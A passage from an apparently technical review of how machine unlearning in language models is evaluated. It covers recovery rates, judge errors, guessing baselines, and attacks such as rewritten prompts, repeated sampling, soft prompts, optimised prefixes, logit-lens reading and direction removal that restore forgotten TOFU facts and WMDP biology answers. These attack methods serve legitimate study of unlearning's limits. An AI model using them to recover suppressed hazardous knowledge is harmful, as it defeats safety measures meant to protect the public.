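Four of the ten scores fall between 0.189 and 0.214, and leaks and non-leaks alternate within that range. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, since no value agrees with the human reader on more than eight of the ten. The wrong answer about the parents has the right form, but it calls the father an architect and the mother a journalist, while in TOFU he is a florist and she is a game developer. Excluding that answer would require a threshold of at least 0.739, which would also exclude every correct answer but one.

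Gupta and colleagues also defend the judge by reporting that its scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L across all 1,280 responses ($r = 0.924$). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROUGE-L has the same flaw. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of a model's answer that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy", when the correct genre is historical fiction. The answer gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8 because the rest of the sentence matches the reference, but their entailment model and language-model judge both give it zero.

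Gupta and colleagues used a different measure for the translated questions. They counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3, and 33 of 1,116 did, which gives the 2.95%. The rate was 10% for all four methods in German and zero for all four in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic script could hardly have shared any words with them. The researchers warn against directly comparing the 2.95% with the rates of 72.8% to 84.3%, and the low figure is poor evidence that translation is harmless.

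Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, give a reason to doubt it. They applied their own unlearning method to a Llama 3 model in English, then used TOFU's statistical test in several languages to compare the result with a retrained model. The unlearned model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi in its own script. The failure shows that the unlearned model still differs from the retrained one, but not that a user could recover a forgotten fact by asking in Hindi.

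### Multiple choice against open answers

The format of the answer can change which unlearning method looks best. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested each resulting model on WMDP with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The NPO and RMU models answered 28% and 27% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the open-ended questions, an entailment model found the correct answer in 2% of NPO's replies and 16% of RMU's, compared with 70% of the original model's. Judged by the open-ended answers, NPO appears to have removed far more than RMU.

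The NPO model's replies suggest that it lost more than the targeted knowledge. On one question, both unlearned models switched from the right option to the same wrong one. When they had to write an answer, the RMU model produced a vague sentence and the NPO model repeated "@nate" over and over. Fan and colleagues also looked at the scores the models gave the four answer letters before choosing. NPO had pushed all four down to a similar low level, while RMU had mainly changed their order. The loss of ability extends beyond biology. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, NPO solved none of the school mathematics problems in a standard test, and RMU solved 90%. On the same model, RMU scored lower than NPO on multiple choice (32% against 36%) but higher on open answers (34% against 28%), so which method seemed to have forgotten more depended on the format.

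Damaged output can also lower recovery rates. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and similar methods generally resisted jailbreak prompts better than RMU, and they suggest that these methods' damaged output is part of the reason. A low recovery rate is a good result only if the model can still answer other questions.

Fan and colleagues also scored the same open answers with a larger entailment model and with GPT-4o-mini. The original model scored 72% with the entailment model and 62% with GPT-4o-mini, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. When judges differ mainly in strictness, it is safer to use rankings within one study than to compare rates across studies.

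### The rate without an attack

A recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the model does when it isn't attacked. Gupta and colleagues report a rate of 72.8% for NPO and 87.5% for the original model. This comparison shows that the unlearning helped little, but measuring how much the attack added would require the same judge to score answers to plain questions. Their "direct" prompts come close to plain questions, and one just tells the model to answer from its training data and give the full facts. These prompts produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, depending on the method, and multiple-choice prompts did so 45% to 70% of the time. High rates evidently didn't require elaborate framing, although the researchers also rewrote and retried prompts that failed.

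With clean rates for both models, it is possible to calculate how much of the lost performance an attack restores:

$$\frac{R_{\text{attack}} - R_{\text{clean}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The fraction is roughly one half for the best of Yuan and colleagues' suffixes. It becomes unstable when unlearning has barely lowered the clean score, as with some image models that kept drawing the erased object.

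### What to report

A report of a recovery rate should state how many items were tested, how many separate people or topics they cover, and whether the original model could answer them. It should also give the sampling settings and the number of attempts per item, including discarded ones. A plot of the recovery rate against the number of attempts is more useful than the final rate alone, because the ranking of methods can change as attempts increase. Lizzo and Heck also ask for a list of the routes tested, such as paraphrases, translations and optimised prompts, because success on one doesn't carry over to the rest.

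A report of a recovery rate should name the judge and the threshold, and give the judge's error rates for each unlearning method and attack, measured on a random sample of replies that people have checked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positive verdicts for an item before counting it as a success. The same judge should also score the clean questions, plain repetition with an equal number of attempts, the original model, and a model that never had the information.

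The most useful addition to a reported recovery rate would be the full set of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to correct the comparisons. With every reply available, another researcher can recalculate the rate using a different judge, threshold or number of attempts.

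## Whether recovered content was remembered, guessed or supplied by the query

A recovery rate, however carefully counted, describes what a model wrote. Papers that report one usually go on to draw a conclusion about the model's weights, and that step needs an argument:

1. The unlearned model's output contains the forgotten content.
2. The query did not supply that content.
3. A retrained model, put through the same search, would not have produced it.
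4. Therefore the unlearned weights still hold information about the forget set.

Errors by automated judges can make the first premise false. The next two premises concern where a correct answer came from, and they overlap because comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten data tests both. The retrained model could also answer correctly by luck or because the query contains the answer. Checking the query separately is still worthwhile because it is easy and most studies of attacks have no retrained model.

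How much a single answer proves depends on how easily a model without the information would have given it. Let $S$ mean that the weights hold the answer, and $a$ that the search produced it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S\mid a)}{P(\neg S\mid a)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid S)}{P(a\mid \neg S)}.$$

The last factor can't exceed $1/P(a\mid\neg S)$. If a model without the information would give the answer 80% of the time, seeing that answer raises the odds that the tested model still has the information by at most 25%. The odds can rise by a factor of up to 1,000 when a model without the information would give the answer only once in 1,000 tries.

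### Answers a model can guess

The example Gupta and colleagues use to illustrate their attack is weak by this measure. They asked a SimNPO model with a forget quality of 0.999 for the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's fictitious authors, and added that the question was important and for academic research. The model named Kuwait City, Kuwait. Its reply matched the reference answer word for word and got full marks from the judge and on ROUGE-L. But "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", and they had asked for a city and a country, so a model never trained on this author's profile would probably write the same sentence.

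Other replies from the same study are much harder to explain as guesses. An AltPO model said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt and described it as "a prestigious French literature prize", exactly as the reference does. An NPO model, asked how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his writing, reproduced the whole 27-word reference answer. The answer included the father's artistic skills and the mother's expertise in sociology, neither of which appeared in the prompt. The judge still scored this reply far below the Kuwait City one. Its scores measure how well a reply matches the reference, not how strongly the reply suggests that the model remembered the answer.

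Names in TOFU can reveal a lot about the answers. One successful example from Rybak and colleagues is a model's statement that a universe inspired by Rajeev Majumdar's novels would be set in a South Asian country. The attack may well have recovered this from the weights, but the surname alone would suggest it.

A model can also answer news questions correctly without having been trained on the articles they came from. Besides the bus number 669, the retrained model that Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled gave other correct answers from articles left out of its training. With 128 samples, it said that hackers had stolen more than 100 gigabytes of data from a Russian weapons-maker, and that Vodafone wanted to cut 11,000 jobs. The model might well have guessed 100 gigabytes, since it is a round number. It is less likely to have guessed 11,000, but may have learned that figure from another article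 still in its training data. In either case, the unlearned models' correct answers to these questions are poor evidence of residual information.

In the TOFU results, subtracting the retrained model's leak@k from another model's shows how much that model leaks beyond what guessing achieves. The table's first row gives the retrained model's rate in percent, and the other rows give each model's difference from that rate in percentage points.

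| Samples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (rate) | 16.9 | 23.6 | 30.8 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 50.8 | 56.5 | 62.2 |
| Original | +11.9 | +17.1 | +21.9 | +25.5 | +27.6 | +28.3 | +27.9 | +26.4 |
| GradDiff | +9.2 | +13.1 | +16.5 | +19.0 | +20.6 | +21.7 | +22.1 | +21.3 |
| NPO | +3.7 | +5.7 | +7.8 | +9.6 | +11.1 | +12.1 | +12.7 | +12.3 |
| BLUR-NPO | −6.0 | −6.7 | −7.0 | −7.3 | −7.4 | −7.1 | −6.9 | −7.0 |
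| LoUK | −12.0 | −15.5 | −17.5 | −17.6 | −15.9 | −13.6 | −8.5 | −2.0 |

At 128 samples, the original model exceeds the retrained one by 26.4 points. GradDiff keeps 21.3 of those points, about four-fifths, and NPO keeps 12.3, slightly less than half. If the 400 questions were independent, the standard error of NPO's difference would be about 3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the questions concern only 20 authors, and the comparison uses a single retrained model. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the retrained model at every number of samples.

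A correct reply is better evidence of memory when the model always picks the most likely token than when the reply appears somewhere among many random samples. NPO's average rate was about the same under both methods, but the retrained model's doubled, from 8.3% with the most likely tokens to 16.8% with random sampling. A retrained model's reply is usually wrong under the first method, but its random samples often include the right answer by chance.

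Totals can also hide differences between models on individual questions. When asked for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date, the NPO model gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, among 128 samples, while the retrained model's most revealing reply named Amos Golan. On another question, BLUR-NPO correctly answered that Ji-Yeon Park writes about leadership, while the retrained model's most revealing reply said psychology. BLUR-NPO may therefore retain some facts about the forgotten authors even though its total is below the retrained model's. One such case is weak evidence, because leadership is an easy guess for a writer of business books and BLUR-NPO's first answer was psychology.

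### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can sometimes infer a forgotten fact from facts it was supposed to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can infer the forgotten fact in one step.

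To measure how often this happens, they picked 200 facts that a model knew from a public database built largely on Wikipedia, and unlearned them with five methods. They did this for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Afterwards they asked the unlearned model about related facts, following chains of up to three links from the subject of the forgotten one. For each related fact the model chose between yes, no and unknown. The fact counted as known if the model chose yes and the entropy of its three answer probabilities,

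$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

was no more than 1. (Complete indecision among the three would give 1.58.) A stronger language model then read the list of known facts and rated from 0 to 5 how surely they implied the forgotten one. The final score is the average fall in this rating as a share of its value before unlearning, so 1 means that nothing supports the fact any longer.

Counting related facts lowered the score by at least a fifth in most settings. In one version of the Llama experiment, NPO scored 0.69 when only the forgotten fact counted and 0.59 when related facts also counted. In a version with Qwen, the scores were 0.39 and 0.24. In both cases the model gave the same answers as before to over 90% of the unrelated questions about nearby facts, so unlearning had left that knowledge largely intact.

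In one case from Wei and colleagues, a model unlearned that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The entropy for that fact rose from 0.25 to 1.13, past the limit. But the model remained confident that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the unlearned fact from these two. The inference is plausible but not valid, because a property company may own buildings that its best-known architects did not work on. The judge was also a stronger model than the unlearned one. Wei and colleagues inspected 50 of its judgments and found that it used only the listed facts, but a user who wanted the answer from the unlearned model alone would have to make the inference themselves.

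Whether this shows residual information depends on the standard used. A model retrained on all the same data except the statement that Mount Fuji is a volcano would still contain the information about the crater and could produce the same conclusion, so its weights would hold as much as the unlearned model's. Wei and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a strong adversary must be unable to infer the fact from anything that remains in the model. That standard suits a developer who has promised that nobody will learn a certain fact from the model. A developer required to delete one document can meet that obligation and still leave the fact inferable. Meeting the stricter standard would require adding the supporting facts to the forget set, and the model would then lose a good deal of information that nobody asked to have removed.

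### Questions that contain the answer

A search with access to the answer can include it in the question. The instructions to the "hacker" model in REBEL forbid this, but it happened in a search that Rybak and colleagues print in full. The question was where Hina Ameen, another TOFU author, grew up and how that might have influenced her writing. According to the reference answer, she grew up in Karachi, whose diverse landscape shaped her understanding of geology.

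A SimNPO model answered the clean query with Karachi, Pakistan, and some remarks on the city's culture. The judge scored this 0.20 and recorded no leak, probably because the reply didn't mention geology. The hacker then asked how the author's "upbringing in Karachi" might have shaped her "unique geological narratives", and the reply scored 0.60. A further rewrite again named Karachi and asked about writing on geology, so the question already contained both halves of the expected answer. The reply scored 0.95 and counted as a successful attack.

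Rybak and colleagues present this as a case where the search made up for an overly strict judge. The model did name the city before any prompt supplied it, and that first reply is the only evidence in the exchange that the weights hold the fact. The model may still have guessed, since the author's name may suggest Pakistan, and Karachi is its largest city. The reply counted in the statistics is not evidence of recall, because its prompt already contained the city's name. Searching each winning prompt for words from the reference answer would flag cases like this one with very little computation.

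No such program would detect a hint, such as the word "universe" in the question about the Star Wars author. To measure how much a hint contributed, researchers would have to give the same prompt to a model that never learned about the author.

### Inputs computed towards the answer

People can't read a soft prompt, so finding out what it contains takes an experiment. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran one with TOFU in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They appended trainable vectors to each question and adjusted them until the model produced the reference answer. Whenever 3,000 steps weren't enough, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. If unlearning removes information, an unlearned model should need more vectors than one that still has it.

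The average number of vectors needed hardly differed between models. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors needed 2.95, and versions unlearned with seven different methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40. The same model before any training on TOFU, when it had no information about the authors, needed 3.07. With more steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The counts varied widely between questions, so the statistical tests could have missed a small effect. But an attack that works equally well on a model that never had the facts can't show that another model retained them.

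Chen and colleagues then removed the question and trained the vectors to make the model output strings of random characters. One vector could produce 150 characters, and ten could produce more than 400. They drew each character from 94 possibilities, so 150 characters contain $150\log_2 94 \approx 980$ bits. A single vector in these models consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each is about 65,000 bits, so the vector can easily hold the string and the model only has to decode it.

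Their conclusion that soft prompts are unsuitable for auditing unlearning is too broad. Their attack optimises towards the answer, whereas the method they set out to test, by Schwinn and colleagues, kept the answer out of the search. Soft prompts trained without the answer can still make a model more willing to guess, so Chen and colleagues' control would be worth repeating on them.

For inputs made of real tokens, one way to limit what the query can carry is to make it short. Feng and colleagues discuss a measure called the adversarial compression ratio,

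$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^\star|},$$

where $x^\star$ is the shortest prompt that makes model $M$ produce the text $y$, and the bars count tokens. If five tokens draw out a 40-token passage word for word, the ratio is 8, and the prompt is unlikely to contain the passage. They recommend treating a high ratio as strong evidence that unlearning failed. It should still come with a control, because predictable text is easy to draw out of any model. In their own test on WMDP, which measured how short a suffix could produce the right answer, an NPO model did better than the original when it had to write the answer out. Unlearning can't have taught it anything, so the measure evidently responds to more than stored knowledge.

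### A prefix tuned on six questions

One dispute over whether the query supplied the answers concerns an attack by Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They optimised a 100-token prefix for the biology questions in WMDP. The unlearning method RMU disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text, and they designed the prefix to keep the model from detecting such text. They tuned it on six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned one had not, then put the same prefix before all 1,273 test questions. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9% for the RMU model and from 29.5% to 46.0% for an NPO model, compared with 64.4% for the original. A model trained only to refuse such questions rose from 27.9% to 49.0%.

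Łucki and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves the weights unchanged can only reach knowledge that is still in them. Feng and colleagues reply that the input can bring knowledge with it. They estimate that the letters of the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions amount to

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits},$$

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry

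$$100\times\log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The prefix is therefore just long enough to contain the answers.

The estimate of what is needed is actually too high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. Information theory gives the minimum number of bits per question for reaching an error rate $e$ on four equally likely options:

$$R(e) = \log_2 4 - h(e) - e\log_2 3,$$

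where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. For $e = 0.461$ this is about 0.27 bits, or 350 bits for the whole test. The prefix could hold that four times over. A language model is very unlikely to decode an optimally compressed answer key, but sheer capacity doesn't rule the objection out.

Even if the prefix could hold the answers, the search would have to get them from somewhere. The answer letters for the six tuning questions contain 12 bits in total. The search had no access to the correct answers to the other 1,267 questions, so it couldn't copy them. Any information the prefix carries about them must have come from one of the models used in the search or from some regularity that the questions share. If it came from the unlearned model, the weights did hold the information, as Łucki and colleagues say. It could also have come from the original model, because the search rewards prefixes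 that keep the unlearned model's activations close to the original's. But the search makes that comparison on only a handful of tuning questions, and it is hard to see how this could pass on the answers to a thousand others.

The more serious possibility is that the search exploits a pattern shared across the questions. If the correct option tended to be the longest, six questions might be enough to find a prefix that favours long options. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in TOFU. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although knowing about one invented author should not help with another. Keeping the test questions out of the search therefore prevents copying, but the search can still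 learn patterns that the test questions share.

The answer format adds to the doubt. With the prefix in place, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as the model's answer and 26.3% when they checked what it wrote. They describe the latter as little improvement over the unlearned model without the prefix. The prefix may mostly shift the model's preferences among letters. Or its effect may be specific to the format it was tuned for, in which case a prefix tuned on written answers would have recovered more of them. Either way, the 53.9% overstates what a person could learn by asking this model questions.

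Feng and colleagues also tried the attack on a model that had not undergone unlearning. They trained a copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on this copy. When they put the prefix before the questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This result shows that a prefix can add 14 points when there is no unlearning to undo. Without a control of this kind, the 24 points that Łucki and colleagues gained on the RMU model can't all be credited to reversed unlearning. Feng and colleagues conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The ordinary model's original training included plenty of biology, and multiple-choice tests often understate what small models have learned, so the prefix may only have helped the model use what it already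 had. The copy had also been trained on the answers to the entire test, so they could have entered the prefix through the copy's gradients. That route was far more limited in the six-question attack.

Overfitting the copy on randomly chosen wrong answers would separate the two explanations. If the resulting prefix pulled the ordinary model towards those same wrong answers, the prefix would have to be supplying them. If accuracy rose anyway, the prefix would be bringing out what the model already knew.

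The six-question prefix probably did recover knowledge that RMU had left in place. Its effect is what one would expect if RMU had only made the model react badly to certain text, and the tests that Łucki and colleagues ran on the model's weights and activations support the same conclusion. But the size of the rise in accuracy doesn't measure how much knowledge survived.

### Putting the knowledge back on purpose

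An attacker who already has the forgotten text can put it in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) bases a general argument on in-context learning, the ability of language models to use information that appears only in the prompt. If a user describes the forgotten knowledge there, the model will behave as though it had never lost it. Even exact unlearning, which leaves no trace of the knowledge in the weights, does not prevent this. The paper concludes that a developer who wants to keep a model from using certain knowledge must also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

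A model trained on only 180 of TOFU's 200 fictitious authors has no information about the rest in its weights. If the prompt included the profile of one of the remaining authors, the model would probably answer nearly all of the 20 questions about that author, for a recovery rate close to 100%. No one would mistake this for an attack on the weights, because the profile is readable in the prompt, but an optimised string that supplied the same information would look like a very successful attack.

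The argument limits what unlearning can achieve for safety, but it doesn't cast doubt on using unlearning to delete data. Somebody who pastes in a person's private details learns nothing private from the reply, and the same goes for a copied chapter of a novel. With hazardous knowledge, the attacker may want the model to reason about material that they have but can't apply, and the harm then comes from the model's general abilities. To prevent it, a developer would have to remove those abilities too, and most of them are also useful for harmless work.

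### Experiments that can tell the difference

Invented facts are the best starting point because the experimenter controls which models have seen them, but they also need to be arbitrary. Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace would have been a useful test if it had been drawn at random from a hundred cities. A model without the information would then be right about 1% of the time, because the name would give no clue to the answer.

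The search should also run without access to the answers to the test questions. An attacker can tune a suffix on some facts and test it on others, as Yuan and colleagues did, or tune it to make the model begin its response with a neutral opening. Tuning on other questions can still exploit patterns in the test, so the evaluation also needs a control model that never saw the forget set.

The same attack, with the same budget, needs to be run on that control in two ways. Sending it the prompts that worked on the unlearned model tests whether they supply or suggest the answer. The search also needs to be repeated from the beginning on the control, because an optimised string may depend on quirks of the model it was made for and fail on another for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Only a new search shows how many answers an attacker can extract by adapting to the control. Pham and colleagues came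 close to this for images when they tried their learned words on a small model that had never seen one of the ten digits.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, but it compares unlearning methods and does not attack them. It adds nonsense facts to a model's training data, some to be forgotten and some to be kept. A control model is trained on the same stream of data without the facts to be forgotten, so the two models differ in little else. The test questions are paraphrases that appear in neither the training nor the unlearning data. Using paraphrases mattered because a method tested on the training phrasings could score well while the model still had the knowledge.

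The attacks on language models described so far satisfy these conditions to different degrees.

| Experiment | Invented facts | Search without the tested answers | Same attack on a model without the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, rewritten prompts | yes | no | no |
| Rybak and colleagues, REBEL on TOFU | yes | no | no |
| Schwinn and colleagues, soft prompts on TOFU | yes | yes | no |
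| Chen and colleagues, soft prompts on TOFU | yes | no | yes |
| Łucki and colleagues, prefix on WMDP | no | yes, except for six | no |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeated sampling on TOFU | yes | yes | yes |

Only repeated sampling meets all three, and it doesn't search for a better query. Its results are the strongest evidence here that GradDiff and NPO leave information about the forgotten authors in the weights. The stronger attacks may well be recovering more of that information. Testing this on TOFU would require fine-tuning one more small model on the retained authors and running each attack a second time.

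A retrained model is usually unavailable for real people and hazardous subjects. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses a matched set of control questions as a partial substitute when it tests whether rounding an unlearned model's weights brings knowledge back. It counts a rise in correct answers as recovery of the target only if accuracy on the control questions doesn't rise by a similar amount. Researchers could apply the same check to prompt attacks. If a prefix raises accuracy on forgotten biology by 20 points and on comparable questions about unrelated subjects by 18, it is mostly making the model better at taking the test. The check won't catch a prefix that contains the forgotten answers, since those would raise only the score on questions about the forgotten subject.

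## Why information stays in the weights of unlearned language models

Repeated sampling on TOFU showed that GradDiff and NPO leave information about the forgotten authors in the weights, but it did not show how that information survives unlearning. Researchers with access to the weights can study this more directly by reading or editing the model's activations while it runs, or by training the model a little further and seeing what information returns.

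Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by a counterfactual. Suppose a model has to forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and the developer had trained and unlearned in the same way, the final weights should be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

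$$I\big(U(\theta), Y\big) = 0.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information the weights contain about the answer. If $I$ is zero, no method can use the weights to do better than guessing. Suppression leaves $I$ above zero because the weights still depend on the answer, even if ordinary questions no longer elicit it. This definition works for facts that can't be inferred from the rest of the training data. For other facts, the weights of a model retrained without the fact would also contain some information about the answer, so only the excess counts as residual information.

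Nobody can calculate this quantity for billions of weights. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, propose a ratio that is easier to estimate. For a forgotten example $x$ with correct answer $y$,

$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]},$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained one, and $x'$ is a randomly altered copy of $x$ that differs from it by at most $\tau$. If the unlearned model gives the old answer for 60 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model for 40, the ratio is 1.5. Values above 1 suggest residual information.

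Hsu and colleagues tested the ratio on image classifiers, not language models. After a classifier unlearned half the training pictures of one class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it showed residual knowledge of more than 7% of them when they were altered very slightly. Hsu and colleagues wrongly take a ratio of 1 to mean that the two models are identical. Each model could recognise half the altered copies, but a different half. Two separately retrained classifiers would also disagree on some altered pictures, so a few ratios above 1 are only weak evidence of residual knowledge.

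A text version of this test would have to reword questions instead of altering pixels, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two questions. A rough equivalent is to sample random replies to the same question. On TOFU, the one-sample leak rate is 1.2 times the retrained model's for NPO and 1.7 times for the original model.

### How the loss can fall while the fact stays

A forget loss depends on what the model does with the texts in the forget set, and any change to the weights that produces the desired behaviour will lower it. Let $g$ be the gradient of the forgotten answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. A small change $\Delta$ alters that log-probability by about $g\cdot\Delta$, so the shortest change that lowers it by an amount $k$ is

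$$\Delta = -\frac{k\,g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

This moves the weights along one direction out of billions. Training by small gradient steps follows a similar path, recalculating the direction at each step. This procedure doesn't retrace the steps by which the model learned the fact. Shankar and colleagues make the same point about gradient ascent, arguing that it adds more training and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. They also describe a middle level between suppression and removal, where unlearning weakens the internal representation without eliminating it. They conclude that no method they reviewed produces a model that matches one retrained without the data.

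The feed-forward part of a transformer layer shows how a fact could survive. Its output is a weighted sum of vectors,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_i m_i(h)\,v_i,$$

where $h$ is the incoming activation, the vectors $v_i$ are part of the weights, and the number $m_i(h)$ sets how strongly each vector contributes for this input. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, follow earlier research in treating these layers as a memory, in which the input selects the vectors and the vectors promote particular concepts. Suppose one of them promotes "Hogwarts". Unlearning could change that vector. It could also lower its coefficient for the questions in the forget set, or add something in a later layer that cancels its effect. All of these make the model less likely to say "Hogwarts", but the last two leave the vector where it was, and a differently worded question may still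 select it.

Peleg and colleagues cite evidence for traces of unlearned information in the weights from Hong and colleagues, whose ConceptVectors dataset links named concepts to particular parameters in the middle layers. Jailbreaks that get past unlearning work along the same directions.

NPO's formula makes an incomplete change likely, because the weight $W_\theta$ on each example shrinks as the forgotten answer becomes less likely. Take a 20-token answer in which every token has become ten times less likely. The probability of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of $10^{20}$, and with $\beta = 0.1$,

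$$W_\theta = \frac{2\cdot(10^{-20})^{0.1}}{(10^{-20})^{0.1}+1} = \frac{0.02}{1.01} \approx 0.02.$$

Training on this answer has almost stopped because its training weight has shrunk. But a token whose probability dropped from 90% to 9% may still be one of the model's most likely choices, and whatever made it likely can remain in place. Shrinking the training weight keeps the model usable but also ends the forgetting early.

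RMU leaves even more of the network alone, since it trains only three layers, out of 32 in Zephyr-7B, a small open model. If it moved the activations on hazardous text exactly onto its fixed vector $c\mathbf{u}$, every token of a hazardous question would have the same activation, and the later layers would have no way of telling what the question was. The facts in those layers would still be there, since their weights never changed, but no edit to the activations further on could make use of them. In practice, the tests below suggest something closer to

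$$h'(t) \approx h(t) + a(t)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}},$$

where $h(t)$ is the original activation for token $t$, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is a fixed direction and $a(t)$ is large for hazardous text. The question is still present under the added disturbance. Łucki and colleagues compare the method to a switch. Once a hazardous term appears, it distorts the activations of every token that follows.

Deeb and Roger built a model in which the forgotten facts must have survived unlearning. They generated random names and birth years and fine-tuned a model on them with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98% of questions correctly. Then they froze the first half, so that the layers that had learned the facts could not change, and ran the unlearning on only the second half. After many attempts, the unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birth years to 35%, not far above the 25% expected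 from guessing among four options, while accuracy on the others was 82%. They then briefly trained the model on some of the forgotten birth years, and on the first attempt this brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%.

Forgotten facts can stay in the weights even when the retain loss, which might protect them by penalising large changes to the model, is weakened. Deeb and Roger weakened it in RMU until the model's accuracy on retained questions had dropped to 25%. When they trained this model further, it still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

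### Reading answers from the middle layers

If a late layer hides an answer, an earlier one may still show it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used a technique called the logit lens to look. A language model turns its last activation into token probabilities by multiplying it with an output matrix $E$, and the logit lens does the same with the activation $h_\ell$ of any layer $\ell$:

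$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_\ell).$$

In one study, researchers "deleted" facts from GPT-J, an openly released model, using ROME, an editing method that rewrites one fact at a time. They then attacked the edited model by collecting likely tokens from its middle layers into a list of candidates, and counted the attack as successful if the list contained the deleted answer. With 20 candidates, the attack recovered 38% of the deleted facts. A second attack, which automatically reworded the question and used the model's replies as candidates, recovered 29%.

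Patil and colleagues have cases in mind where a list of 20 candidates would do real harm. An attacker can try 20 passwords, and someone who asked for their phone number to be deleted would hardly accept finding it on a list of ten. But the long list makes the 38% figure weaker evidence that the model retained the fact, because when the answer is a country, as in their example about Spain, 20 plausible candidates will often include the right one by chance.

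Patil and colleagues extended the edit to also suppress the answer in the middle layers, and the success rate of the logit lens dropped from 38% to 2.4%. This drop can't show that the fact is gone, because a model can also store information in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning with RMU, scoring the answer letters at every layer on the biology questions in WMDP. The best layer of the original model gave 66.2% correct answers, but the best layer of the RMU model gave only 31.8%, close to guessing. Other tests recovered nearly all of the RMU model's original accuracy. The logit lens probably failed because RMU disturbs the activations early in the network, so every later layer works on disturbed input. The method works better when the model retrieves a fact first and suppresses it in later layers.

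### Taking the disturbance out again

The description of RMU as an added disturbance leads to a direct test, which is to subtract it. Łucki and colleagues ran the original and unlearned models on questions about the forget set, which an OpenAI model had written from biology papers, and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer:

$$\mathbf{r}_\ell = \mathrm{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}\big) - \mathrm{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{original}}\big).$$

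While the unlearned model answered the test questions, they removed the part of every activation that lay along this direction:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - (h_\ell\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_\ell$ is $\mathbf{r}_\ell$ scaled to length 1. The weights stayed as they were. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly after this and other tests. The original model scored 64.4%. The last column is a model that the researchers trained to refuse such questions, as a comparison with ordinary safety training.

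| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading the best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Setting selected weights to zero | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

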